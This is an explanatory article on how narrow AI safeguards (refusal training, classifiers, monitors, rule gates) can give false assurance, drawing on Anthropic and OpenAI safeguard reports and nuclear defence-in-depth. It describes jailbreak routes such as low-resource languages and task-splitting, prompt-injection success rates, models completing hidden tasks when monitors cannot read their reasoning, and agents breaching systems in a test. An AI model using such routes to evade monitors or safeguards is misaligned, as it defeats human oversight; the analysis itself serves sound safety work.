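# Narrow safeguards around AI systems and false assurance about untested failures

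## Safeguards, layers and the question of false assurance

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits a harmful failure of an AI system. Developers usually use several on one system. For example, they train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, run a second program that scans what users type, and block the system's access to networks it does not need. Many safeguards are narrow, meaning their builders designed and tested them against one known failure, one kind of attacker or one route to harm.

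A narrow safeguard can work as intended and still leave people with a wrong idea of how safe the system is. This is false assurance, or confidence in a broad claim ("the system is safe") that rests on evidence for a narrower one ("the system refuses to help with nerve agents"). People disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters.

### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by a large international group of researchers, defines a safeguard slightly more narrowly, as a protective measure against an AI system causing harm. The wider sense is useful because it includes measures that help only after some harm has occurred. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm after an agent has deleted a file can't save that file, but it may save many others.

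*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the standard engineering definition of failure, which is a departure from a system's specified or expected behaviour. A failure mode is a particular way of failing, and safeguards also have failure modes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines a safety technique's failure mode as a condition in which the technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. For instance, chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, so a request in Swahili is a possible failure mode of refusal training.

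Someone who uses Swahili for that purpose is attempting a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. People also jailbreak models by writing the request in Morse code, or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asking them in separate conversations.

A safeguard's scope is the set of failures, actors and conditions for which its developer claims it works. Some developers publish this scope. Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service for running models, has adjustable filters for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Developers can also limit the scope to certain actors. In its risk reports, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Anthropic claims protection against non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders,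 but not against sophisticated insiders or nation states.

Severity is how much harm a failure does, as distinct from how often it happens. Risk combines the two, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the usual formula:

risk = severity × frequency

Two risks can be equal under this formula but differ greatly in how easily staff can detect them. A fault that costs £1,000 a hundred times a year and one that costs £10 million once a century both have an expected cost of £100,000 a year. Staff will find the frequent fault in the logs within a week, but several years of clean logs are almost no evidence about the rare one.

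### The layers around an AI system in 2026

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, sorts current practice by where it acts: on the model, on its deployment, or on the decision to release it. With malfunctions and tool-using systems included as well as misuse, the common layers are these:

- Filtering of training data removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), an industry document, warns that the knowledge can come back through later training or through material supplied while the model is in use.
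- Refusal training teaches the model to turn harmful requests down. The knowledge stays in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, points out that anyone with a copy of the weights can easily train the refusals away.
- Input and output classifiers are separate models that scan requests and answers for forbidden content. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a flagged request can go to a less capable model instead, and in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger that, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts.
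- Probes are small detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes adding them to catch cyber abuse of GPT-5.6, and research covered in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* found that a probe and a classifier together can cut both the running cost and the error rate.
- Rule gates apply to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Ordinary program code checks each action against fixed rules and blocks the ones that break them, though *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) concedes that not every desirable safety property will go into a rule.
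- Monitoring means that programs, and sometimes people, review what the system does, during the work or afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* includes monitoring of full trajectories, that is, every step the model takes together with the reasoning it writes out.
- Access limits reserve the most dangerous capabilities for chosen users. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
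- Isolation, or sandboxing, runs the system where it cannot reach the outside world. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws the lesson that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models.

GovAI also counts evaluations before release as a safeguard practice. These tests help developers decide whether to release a model and which layers of safeguards to put around it, but they don't block anything themselves.

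### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

None of these layers is reliable alone. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers using prompt injection, a family of attacks that slip instructions past a model's safeguards, got through about half the time when given ten tries at a model. Developers therefore use several layers, an approach called defence in depth, so that harm requires all of them to fail.

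The standard picture of layered safeguards comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000), written for doctors, drew on nuclear power and aviation. Each defence in a hazardous system is like a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes in it. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard passes through.

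Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, such as the operators at Chernobyl who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build in, often years earlier, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. He thought latent conditions were the better target because people can find and repair them before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

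*Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement for Reason's Swiss cheese model, repeats the complaint that the model is simple and static. This is truer of his drawing than of his article, which describes holes that continually open, shut and move. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes that the model directs attention to randomness and away from deliberate action, which is a more awkward problem for AI. Somebody who tries one jailbreak after another is deliberately searching for holes that line up.

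Bengio and colleagues nonetheless adapt the diagram to AI, with layers for training, filters and other controls at deployment, monitoring after release, and society's capacity to absorb harm. They judge that every current technique is flawed but that layering can still give much stronger protection. That depends on the layers having different weaknesses. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore requires layers to draw on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component does not defeat them all.

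### An invented example: the laboratory assistant

Suppose a university biology laboratory gives its staff an AI agent that can search the literature, order supplies, book equipment and run the software that controls the sample freezers. The agent has three safeguards. The developer trained the underlying model to refuse dangerous requests. A classifier scans every message for signs of biological-weapons work. A rule gate blocks orders for listed pathogens and toxins, blocks any purchase above £500, and limits the agent to approved tools, including the freezer software.

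Before launch, the supplier tests the classifier on a large set of weapons requests, and it stops 99% of them. The laboratory's director reads that the assistant has passed its safety tests and lets it work unattended at weekends.

One Friday a technician asks the assistant to make room for a delivery. The assistant misreads an inventory field, mistakes a bank of full freezers for empty ones, and puts them into maintenance mode, which starts defrosting them and silences their temperature alarms. By Monday the only samples from a twenty-year study of a rare disease have thawed.

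No safeguard broke down. The request was harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse it. The messages contained nothing about weapons. The freezer software was on the approved list, and the rule gate let the command through. In Reason's terms, the silenced alarm was a latent condition, which somebody had designed into the maintenance mode long before the assistant was deployed.

### The concern in five steps

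The worry about narrow safeguards is an argument with several parts, and each part could be true or false without the others.

1. A safeguard covers only certain failures. The laboratory's classifier had no bearing on freezers, and its builders never claimed that it did. Developers choose where to spend their effort, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, names bioweapons and offensive cybersecurity as the areas that have had the most of it. Even there, resistance to jailbreaks varied substantially from one provider to another.

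2. Severe events need different protections. A severe event is one with very large harm, or one in which the ordinary protections have already failed. Once the freezers begin to warm, screening requests is no use, while an alarm on a separate circuit or duplicate samples in another building would be. Older industries settle in advance which worst cases their protections must withstand, called the design basis. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that severe risks call for a radically different approach, because nobody can wait to observe them before deciding what to do.

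3. Other layers may not fill the gap, because layers can fail together. All three of the laboratory's safeguards passed the defrost command for much the same reason, which is that it looked like housekeeping.

4. Tests may not reveal the gap. Nobody at the supplier tried the freezers. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing on its own is insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks. What the testers count matters too. In one set of trials in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the model Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82%, but violations took effect at a rate of only 41%, because outside controls blocked the rest. A tester who recorded only the harm done would have missed half the attempts.

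5. People rely on the safeguard for more than it covers. The director took a result about weapons requests for a result about the assistant. Psychologists call the general tendency to trust machines more than they deserve automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the limits of human oversight. Better evidence about a safeguard does not always cure this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a way for a developer to prove that a given guardrail really ran, and cautions that a guardrail which ran can still have made a mistake or fallen to a jailbreak.

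A critic needs to refute only part of this. If some other layer does protect the freezers, the gap in the classifier's coverage does no harm. If a test reveals the problem, the laboratory can fix it before launch. If the director knows exactly what the 99% refers to, she has no false assurance, although the samples may still thaw.

### The case for narrow safeguards

A safeguard against one danger is useful even if it leaves others unaddressed. Before the laboratory had its classifier, a malicious student who asked the assistant for help with a toxin had to get past only the model's own refusals. Removing the classifier would bring that danger back without making the freezers any safer. Everyday safety devices are narrow in the same way. Smoke alarms do not detect burglars, and householders do not feel deceived by this.

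Safeguards can have large measured benefits. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without a rule gate. On one benchmark, adding the gate reduced the share of unsafe results from 52% to zero and raised the agent's task completion score from 0.36 to 0.48. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as a very effective way to reduce accidental harm and misuse, though it notes that some attacks get past them. Reason, whose model is about how defences fail, wrote that defences mostly do their job very effectively.

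Stacking imperfect layers can help far more than improving one of them. Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, and harm occurs only when all of them fail at once, the chance of harm is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. That is a best case, because the chance would be one in ten if they always failed together. The comparison still shows why a developer might sensibly add a mediocre layer to a system that already has several.

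A safeguard does not have to mislead anyone if its scope is declared. Google names its four categories, and Anthropic names the attackers it does not claim to stop. A customer who reads those statements and still assumes protection against everything has made their own mistake. The remedy is to state the scope more plainly or put it where the customer will see it, rather than to withhold the safeguard.

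Much of the remaining disagreement is about how safeguards change people's behaviour. A narrow safeguard leaves people worse off only if the extra risks they take because of it outweigh the harm it prevents. In the laboratory, that means weighing the harm prevented when the classifier blocks weapons requests against the added risk on weekends when the director leaves nobody on duty because of the classifier.

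## What a narrow safeguard covers and what it leaves out

The argument starts from the premise that a safeguard covers only certain failures, though it is harder to see how much a given safeguard leaves out. A supplier who announces that a filter "blocks 99% of dangerous requests" has not said which dangers the filter covers, who wrote the test requests, or which version of the product the testers used.

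### Five dimensions of scope

A developer can state the scope of a safeguard along five dimensions:

- The harm is the damage that the safeguard should prevent, such as a biological attack, a data leak or the loss of a freezer full of samples.
- The actor is whoever or whatever would cause the harm. This may be a malicious user, a careless one, an outside hacker, an employee of the developer, or the AI system itself.
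- The route is the way from the actor to the harm. Somebody who wants a toxin recipe from a chatbot can ask outright, use a jailbreak, steal the model's weights, or log in with credentials stolen from a customer whom the developer trusts.
- The version and configuration are the exact model and its settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, which Mythos lacks.
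- The conditions of use are the tools the system can reach, the place where it works and the people who supervise it.

Anthropic (2026) reports that in its tests, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes judged a user's body from a photograph, for instance whether their waist was slim enough for modelling. A standing instruction to the model reduced this behaviour on Anthropic's own website, but a company that builds its own product on the same model has to write such an instruction itself.

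How a model is used can matter even more. Testers attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2026, with instructions hidden in material it was reading. Given fifteen attempts, they succeeded 0.2% of the time when the model was writing code and 24.4% of the time when it was operating a computer through the screen. The overall rate of 7.1% is a poor guide to either use.

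Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the US aviation regulator certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It assesses software only in its role in a particular aeroplane, because the hazards are in the surroundings and the same code can be harmless in one aircraft and dangerous in another.

A safety claim holds only where all five dimensions match. Suppose a developer distinguishes four harms, three kinds of actor, five routes, two configurations and three sets of conditions. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 360 combinations, and testing one gives direct evidence only about that one. Many of the other 359 will be impossible or will behave alike, so the real gap is much smaller. But extending the result to each other combination still requires a reason.

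### Narrow, weak and general safeguards

A narrow safeguard covers few failures, whereas a weak one works badly on the failures it does cover. The usual measure of weakness is the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that the safeguard lets through. A classifier that stops 99% of requests about biological weapons is narrow but strong. A filter that looks for the word "anthrax" is narrow and weak, since anyone can get past it by misspelling the word.

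A general safeguard works against many failures, including some that its builders never thought of. Refusal training is fairly general, because developers teach a model to turn down requests involving fraud, malware and weapons, but it is rather weak against determined people. Anthropic observed in 2025 that publicly known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most models. Even general safeguards leave some failures uncovered. Cutting an agent off from the internet prevents every failure that needs the internet, but does not stop the agent from giving its user bad advice.

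More work on the same problem will improve a weak safeguard, but it won't broaden a narrow one. Raising the laboratory classifier's score from 99% to 99.9%, for example, would not help with the freezers. Narrowness is also harder to detect, because testers who draw their cases from inside a safeguard's scope will discover that it is weak but can test for years without discovering that it is narrow.

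### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures of May 2025

Anthropic sets protections for each model according to what it can do, using numbered AI Safety Levels. It first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model needed this level and applied it as a precaution. ASL-3 includes measures to protect the model's weights from theft and deployment measures that limit what people can get out of the model.

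Anthropic designed the deployment measures on the assumption that the attacker has basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, and wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. After consulting biosecurity specialists, it concluded that such projects are long, difficult and prone to failure, so the attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Because the model refuses direct questions, the attacker would also need a jailbreak that keeps working from question to question without making the answers vague. Anthropic calls this a highly effective universal jailbreak, and the deployment measures are mainly meant to make such jailbreaks rare and short-lived.

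The first part of the safeguard is a set of real-time classifiers, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, that block harmful requests and answers as they appear. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into three categories: forbidden, acceptable but close to dangerous, and plainly harmless. It then generated artificial requests and answers in each category and trained the classifiers on them.

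Offline monitoring looks for whatever the classifiers missed. Because nobody is waiting for an answer at this stage, Anthropic can use slower and more powerful classifiers. These cannot retract an answer the user has already read, but they can reveal that a jailbreak is circulating. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for such jailbreaks.

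Rapid response then repairs the classifiers by having a language model write many variations on a newly discovered jailbreak, which staff use to train a new classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial of this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying one can take days.

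Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less, which is at most 73 days a year. Losing access between jailbreaks could derail a project that needs months of steady advice. It would matter much less to someone who needs advice for a single afternoon, and Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against threats where a little guidance is enough.

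#### What the tests covered

The largest tests with human attackers used earlier classifiers. In a public challenge, contestants tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. On all but one question, their answers were poorer than those of a model without safeguards. On that question, successful jailbreaks scored slightly higher, at 4.8 points against 4.4.

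Shortly before release, Anthropic ran automated tests on near-final classifiers. It turned 25 harmful biology questions into 10,000 prompts by disguising them with known jailbreak techniques, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They blocked only 64.6% of one public set of biology questions and 72.3% of another. The people who compiled those two sets had deliberately left out the most dangerous questions, so the lower figures are less alarming than they look.

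Anthropic also tested how much a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It asked 24 people with a technical education but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both. This is encouraging, but groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that every jailbreak would help as little.

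The safeguard tested in the public challenge differed from the one customers received in two of the five dimensions, harm and version. Contestants attacked classifiers for chemical weapons, but Anthropic at first deployed classifiers only for biological weapons. The deployed classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic had aimed for fewer false alarms, so it cautioned that they might be less robust.

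#### What Anthropic excluded

In its announcement of the measures, Anthropic named three things that they do not aim to prevent:

- harms unrelated to CBRN weapons
- jailbreaks that are not universal
- the extraction of single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

Each exclusion is reasonable if the assumptions about the attacker are right. Someone who needs months of help gains little from a formula that is in any encyclopedia. But if an attacker needs only a few good answers, the second exclusion is a serious gap.

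The security half also has exclusions, including state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. The company excludes these because it expects further tests to confirm that the model adds little to what such programmes can already do.

Anthropic's policy requires the measures to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic interprets this as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledges that others might read the phrase as covering every route or requiring complete success, and explains why it doesn't read it that way. The first step of the argument is hardly in dispute here, since the developer states in writing that its safeguards aren't meant to cover every route.

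### What protects Claude Opus 5.5

By September 2026, Anthropic's biological safeguards had become broader. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to give significant help to people with basic training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and runs real-time classifiers to prevent the model from giving that help. It also restricts the model's help with some advanced biology research that could be used for both medicine and weapons.

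Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 do not have the broader restriction. They use the filters of an older model, Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic judges them much less capable of developing new weapons than Opus 5.5 or other recent models. A customer may read that "Claude has biological safeguards," which is true of all three models, but the safeguards cover more on Opus 5.5 than on the other two.

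Outside biology, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, such as writing malware, when tested without the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products. It refused 79.5% of a set of harmful tasks that involved controlling a computer, such as collecting people's data without permission. Neither result measures how well the biology classifiers work.

The classifiers also do little about harm that the model might cause on its own initiative. For this, Anthropic relies partly on monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In tests where Opus 5.5 had to carry out a hidden task during an ordinary assignment, these monitors almost always caught it. When the monitor could not see the reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test. The safeguard therefore depends on the monitor seeing the model's reasoning, which Anthropic says it can do in practice.

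### The cyber restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) classes the model as the company's first at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's restrictions are broader than ASL-3 in one respect. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), they aim to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The measures listed in Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) fit both aims, since they include stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model, as well as monitoring.

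Legitimate use is harder to separate from misuse with the cyber restrictions than with the biology classifiers. Few people have an innocent need for instructions on spreading a pathogen, but engineers and criminals both need to find a security flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version will review code for security but will not create exploits. After the first group of testers, OpenAI planned to extend access to advanced defensive work through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. Axios reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may still flag legitimate work as misuse.

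Anthropic set a different limit for Claude Opus 5. Users may search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually sell it (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). This is presumably because a program's owner has its source code and an attacker often does not. The rule restricts how users can look for flaws, and it doesn't separate attackers from defenders when the source code is public.

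Android Central describes Astra as capable of hiding its reasoning from internal monitors. If so, monitoring that depends on reading that reasoning covers less than it appears to, and OpenAI has to rely more on checking what the model does.

### How the main misuse safeguards differ

GovAI's August 2026 survey, by Duan, Kara and co-authors, covers five practices: filtering training data, further training after the main run, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. The survey is about extreme misuse by non-state actors, mainly through CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, so it doesn't cover an accident with a freezer. Each practice is broad on some dimensions of scope and narrow on others.

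Filtering training data covers a narrow set of harms, because it removes only the knowledge that developers decide to take out. But it works against any user with any jailbreak, and it keeps working after the developer has lost control of the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download, ranks filtering among the most durable defences available. It cites studies in which models with filtered training data resisted later attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge far better than models that developers had patched after training. Filtering is weaker when the model has a search tool, which can supply what the filter removed. Researchers also do not yet know which training material produces which abilities, so it is hard to be sure what to remove.

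Refusal training, which takes place after the main training run, can cover a long list of harms, but a jailbreak can bypass it and a little further training can undo it. The Frontier Model Forum also places targeted "unlearning" at this stage. Developers use unlearning to try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, but further training can undo that as well.

Monitoring and access control work only while the developer controls the model. A classifier that runs on the developer's computers has no effect on a stolen copy. Access control screens people rather than requests, so it offers little protection against an approved customer who turns malicious or a thief who uses someone else's account.

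Evaluations extend only to the capabilities that somebody chose to evaluate.

These differences are a reason to use the practices together. Filtering the training data can protect a downloaded model that runs without a classifier, and a classifier can catch a dangerous document that a user gives to a model trained on filtered data.

### Why developers choose narrow safeguards

A broad safeguard blocks more harmless work than a narrow one. The question "What is protein?" set off a biology filter on Claude Fable 5, which hindered the person asking without making anyone safer. *Claude Opus 5*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Opus 5's narrower safeguards cut the share of tasks that set off Anthropic's safety classifiers from 42% to 5% on one benchmark. thezvi considers this a great trade for anyone who can accept 99% protection instead of 100%. The retraining in ASL-3's rapid response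 made the classifiers much stronger, but wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Narrow claims are also easier to check. An expert can write 25 dangerous biology questions, disguise them in hundreds of ways and count how many get past the safeguard. Nobody can test the broader claim that a model is safe this way. Outsiders can also try to refute a definite claim, and Anthropic pays people who do so by finding universal jailbreaks.

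Limited effort also achieves more if developers focus it on the worst harms. Anthropic adds that a filter on a small number of topics annoys few people, so few have a motive to break it. Those with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that developers may be concentrating on too few kinds of harm. They criticise the commitments made at an international AI conference in Seoul for focusing on catastrophes that malicious users might cause with very powerful future systems. They argue that mediocre AI could do serious damage without any malice, for example by doing people's jobs badly or spreading poor information until the public stops trusting institutions.

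This objection applies more to a company's whole programme than to any single safeguard. Each safeguard can be as narrow as its builders like, as long as somebody has listed the harms that they together leave uncovered. A company that publishes excellent results for its safeguards against biological weapons but keeps no such list is open to the objection.

### How a safeguard can create a hazard: the 737 MAX

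A protective function can also create a new danger. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner flight-control software called MCAS to correct how the aircraft handled when its nose rose too steeply. If a sensor measured too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed down the noses of aircraft that were flying normally, and two of them crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

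Bloomfield and Rushby call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes a typical but egregious example of a failure in requirements, because nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. This violated civil aviation's principle that no single fault may lead to catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all failures of modern aircraft to the stage at which engineers decide whether the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and none to the later stage at which they check the software against its specification. More tests of whether MCAS pushed the nose down after a high sensor reading would not have helped, because it was designed to do that.

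The remedy is to treat every new safeguard as a new part of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an electronics compartment that might catch fire. Engineers add equipment to put the fire out, then ask what happens if that equipment fails or goes off by mistake, and change the design again if necessary. They repeat this until they find no new hazards.

AI safeguards can create hazards in a similar way, though so far with less dramatic results. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its classifiers, which would otherwise block their legitimate research. The exemption creates a new route to harm, since anyone who steals such a customer's access key gets an unfiltered model. Anthropic lists such theft as a threat and watches for leaked keys.

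Restrictions on hacking can also hinder people defending against it. As thezvi understands the reports, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond to the July 2026 attack on the company with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, although they could have applied for an exemption. thezvi blames Hugging Face for this. But a company under attack is badly placed to apply, and a developer can foresee that some customers will not have applied beforehand.

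### The five dimensions in the laboratory

Suppose that the supplier of the laboratory assistant got its 99% by testing the classifier by itself, on one typed request at a time. The test and the accident then differ on every dimension:

| Dimension | The supplier's test | The freezer accident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Help with biological weapons | Loss of irreplaceable samples |
| Actor | A person with bad intentions | The assistant, which misread a field |
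| Route | A typed request | A command to the freezer software |
| Version and configuration | The classifier alone | The whole assistant, with its tools connected |
| Conditions of use | A supervised trial | A weekend with nobody on duty |

A student who wants help with a toxin, and who spreads the work over forty innocent-looking questions, matches the supplier's test in harm and actor but not in route. That one difference is enough to make the 99% weak evidence about the student, even though the supplier built the classifier to prevent this danger.

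The rule gate came closest to preventing the accident. It acts on commands regardless of intent, so it can stop an honest mistake by the assistant as well as a malicious order. It failed only because no rule covered the maintenance mode of an approved tool. The laboratory could add a rule requiring a person to confirm any use of maintenance mode.

The new rule would need the same scrutiny as MCAS. Maintenance mode probably silences the temperature alarms so that a planned defrost does not set them off. That was sensible, but it helped to destroy the samples. Requiring confirmation could delay an urgent repair on a Saturday night, so the laboratory would also have to decide who is on call to give it.

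## Safeguards for normal operation and safeguards for severe events

Requiring someone to confirm every use of maintenance mode might have prevented the freezer accident, but it would not help once samples are already warming. The argument's second step is that severe events need their own measures, so a good record of preventing failures is little evidence that anyone can cope with one.

Nuclear engineers have developed this distinction further than most and have written it into international standards. As Dung and Mai note, it is widely accepted that a nuclear power station needs reliable normal operation, surveillance, and emergency plans in case safety measures fail.

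### The design basis and what lies beyond it

Nobody can design a reactor around every possible accident, so engineers choose a set of worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest impact on the reactor building, and make sure the plant can withstand them. These cases are the plant's design basis. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the design basis puts a bound on an infinite range of possibilities. A plant that survives the biggest wave in the set should also survive every smaller one.

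A serious accident can still fall within the design basis. For example, the plant has an emergency cooling system in case a large cooling pipe bursts. Events beyond the design basis are larger than the engineers assumed, or combine failures they did not expect to coincide, such as the loss of every source of electrical power. Bad handling can also push an accident beyond the design basis. At Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, a malfunction that the plant should have survived led to a melted reactor core, partly because the operators' training had not prepared them for it.

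The International Atomic Energy Agency sets international standards for nuclear safety. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by a group of the agency's expert advisers, accepts that nobody can rule out conditions beyond the design basis. Plants therefore prepare for these conditions too, but under less stringent rules, and engineers analyse them using best estimates. So even in the nuclear industry, the evidence for protections against severe events tends to be weaker than the evidence for ordinary protections.

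AI developers make a similar choice when they decide which attackers to defend against, as Anthropic did for ASL-3. Security engineers call the attacker a system is designed to withstand its design basis threat. Anthropic's design basis threat does not include a state weapons programme.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be difficult to list enough design basis events for AI, because the events can vary in so many ways. Nor does handling the worst case guarantee that a safeguard will handle milder ones. A wall that stops a ten-metre wave will stop a five-metre wave, but jailbreaks can't be ranked on a single scale, so a classifier that stops an ingenious jailbreak in English may miss a plain request in Swahili.

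### The five levels of defence

Early nuclear plants generally had three levels of defence: cautious design, control of day-to-day operation, and engineered safety features for accidents that the designers had foreseen. Later research and experience, including the accidents at Three Mile Island and at Chernobyl in 1986, led the industry to plan for accidents that get past all three. The IAEA's advisers set out the resulting five levels in 1996:

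| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, and high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, and surveillance |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety features and accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Additional measures and accident management |
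| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

If one level fails, the next takes over. Levels 1 and 2 are safeguards for normal operation, which keep a working plant within its intended limits. Level 3 is the last of the ordinary protections, and a severe event begins when it fails. Levels 4 and 5 are safeguards for severe events. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the same five levels.

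The advisers gave prevention first priority. A plant generally performs worse once it leaves normal conditions, so measures that keep it in those conditions are more effective and more predictable than measures that act later. This counts against reading step 2 as advice to developers to put less effort into prevention.

But the advisers also ruled that having several elements of defence in depth does not justify continuing to operate without one of them. Excellent welding, for example, does not excuse an operator from having an emergency plan. Under the same rule, an AI developer with very good classifiers still could not release a model without a working way to withdraw it.

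Two further lessons from the history of reactor accidents apply to AI, and the first is about time. Researchers found that in most severe accidents, a substantial period passes between the initial fault and when core damage becomes unavoidable, which gives trained staff time to intervene. An AI agent may not leave that time, since it can delete a database in seconds, whereas the laboratory's samples took a weekend to thaw.

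The industry also developed "symptom-oriented" emergency procedures, which tell operators how to respond to what they can see, such as a rising temperature, without first working out which accident is happening. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a standing instruction to suspend the agent's access whenever it touches a system that its task does not require, whether the cause is a jailbreak, a bug, a misread field or something staff did not foresee.

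### Fukushima

The original design of the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The plant's owner raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. On 11 March 2011, after a very large earthquake, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant.

The reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and cooling it required electricity. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) lists the power sources that the plant lost: external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries. The earthquake cut the external lines, the water caused most of the other losses, and three reactor cores melted.

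The plant had backup power supplies that protected it against the breakdown of a generator, but several of them were within reach of the same flood. Ee and colleagues repeat an earlier investigation's conclusion that the owner should have waterproofed some of this equipment or moved it to higher ground. The IAEA's advisers had written 15 years earlier that flooding could cause an accident and at the same time disable the means of dealing with it.

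Some critics object to calling Fukushima a "beyond design basis" accident, because they think the owner simply chose the wrong design basis. If they are right, the phrase makes a poor decision sound like bad luck, and the obvious remedy is to assume a bigger wave. At Hamaoka, another coastal plant in Japan, the owner built an 18-metre embankment.

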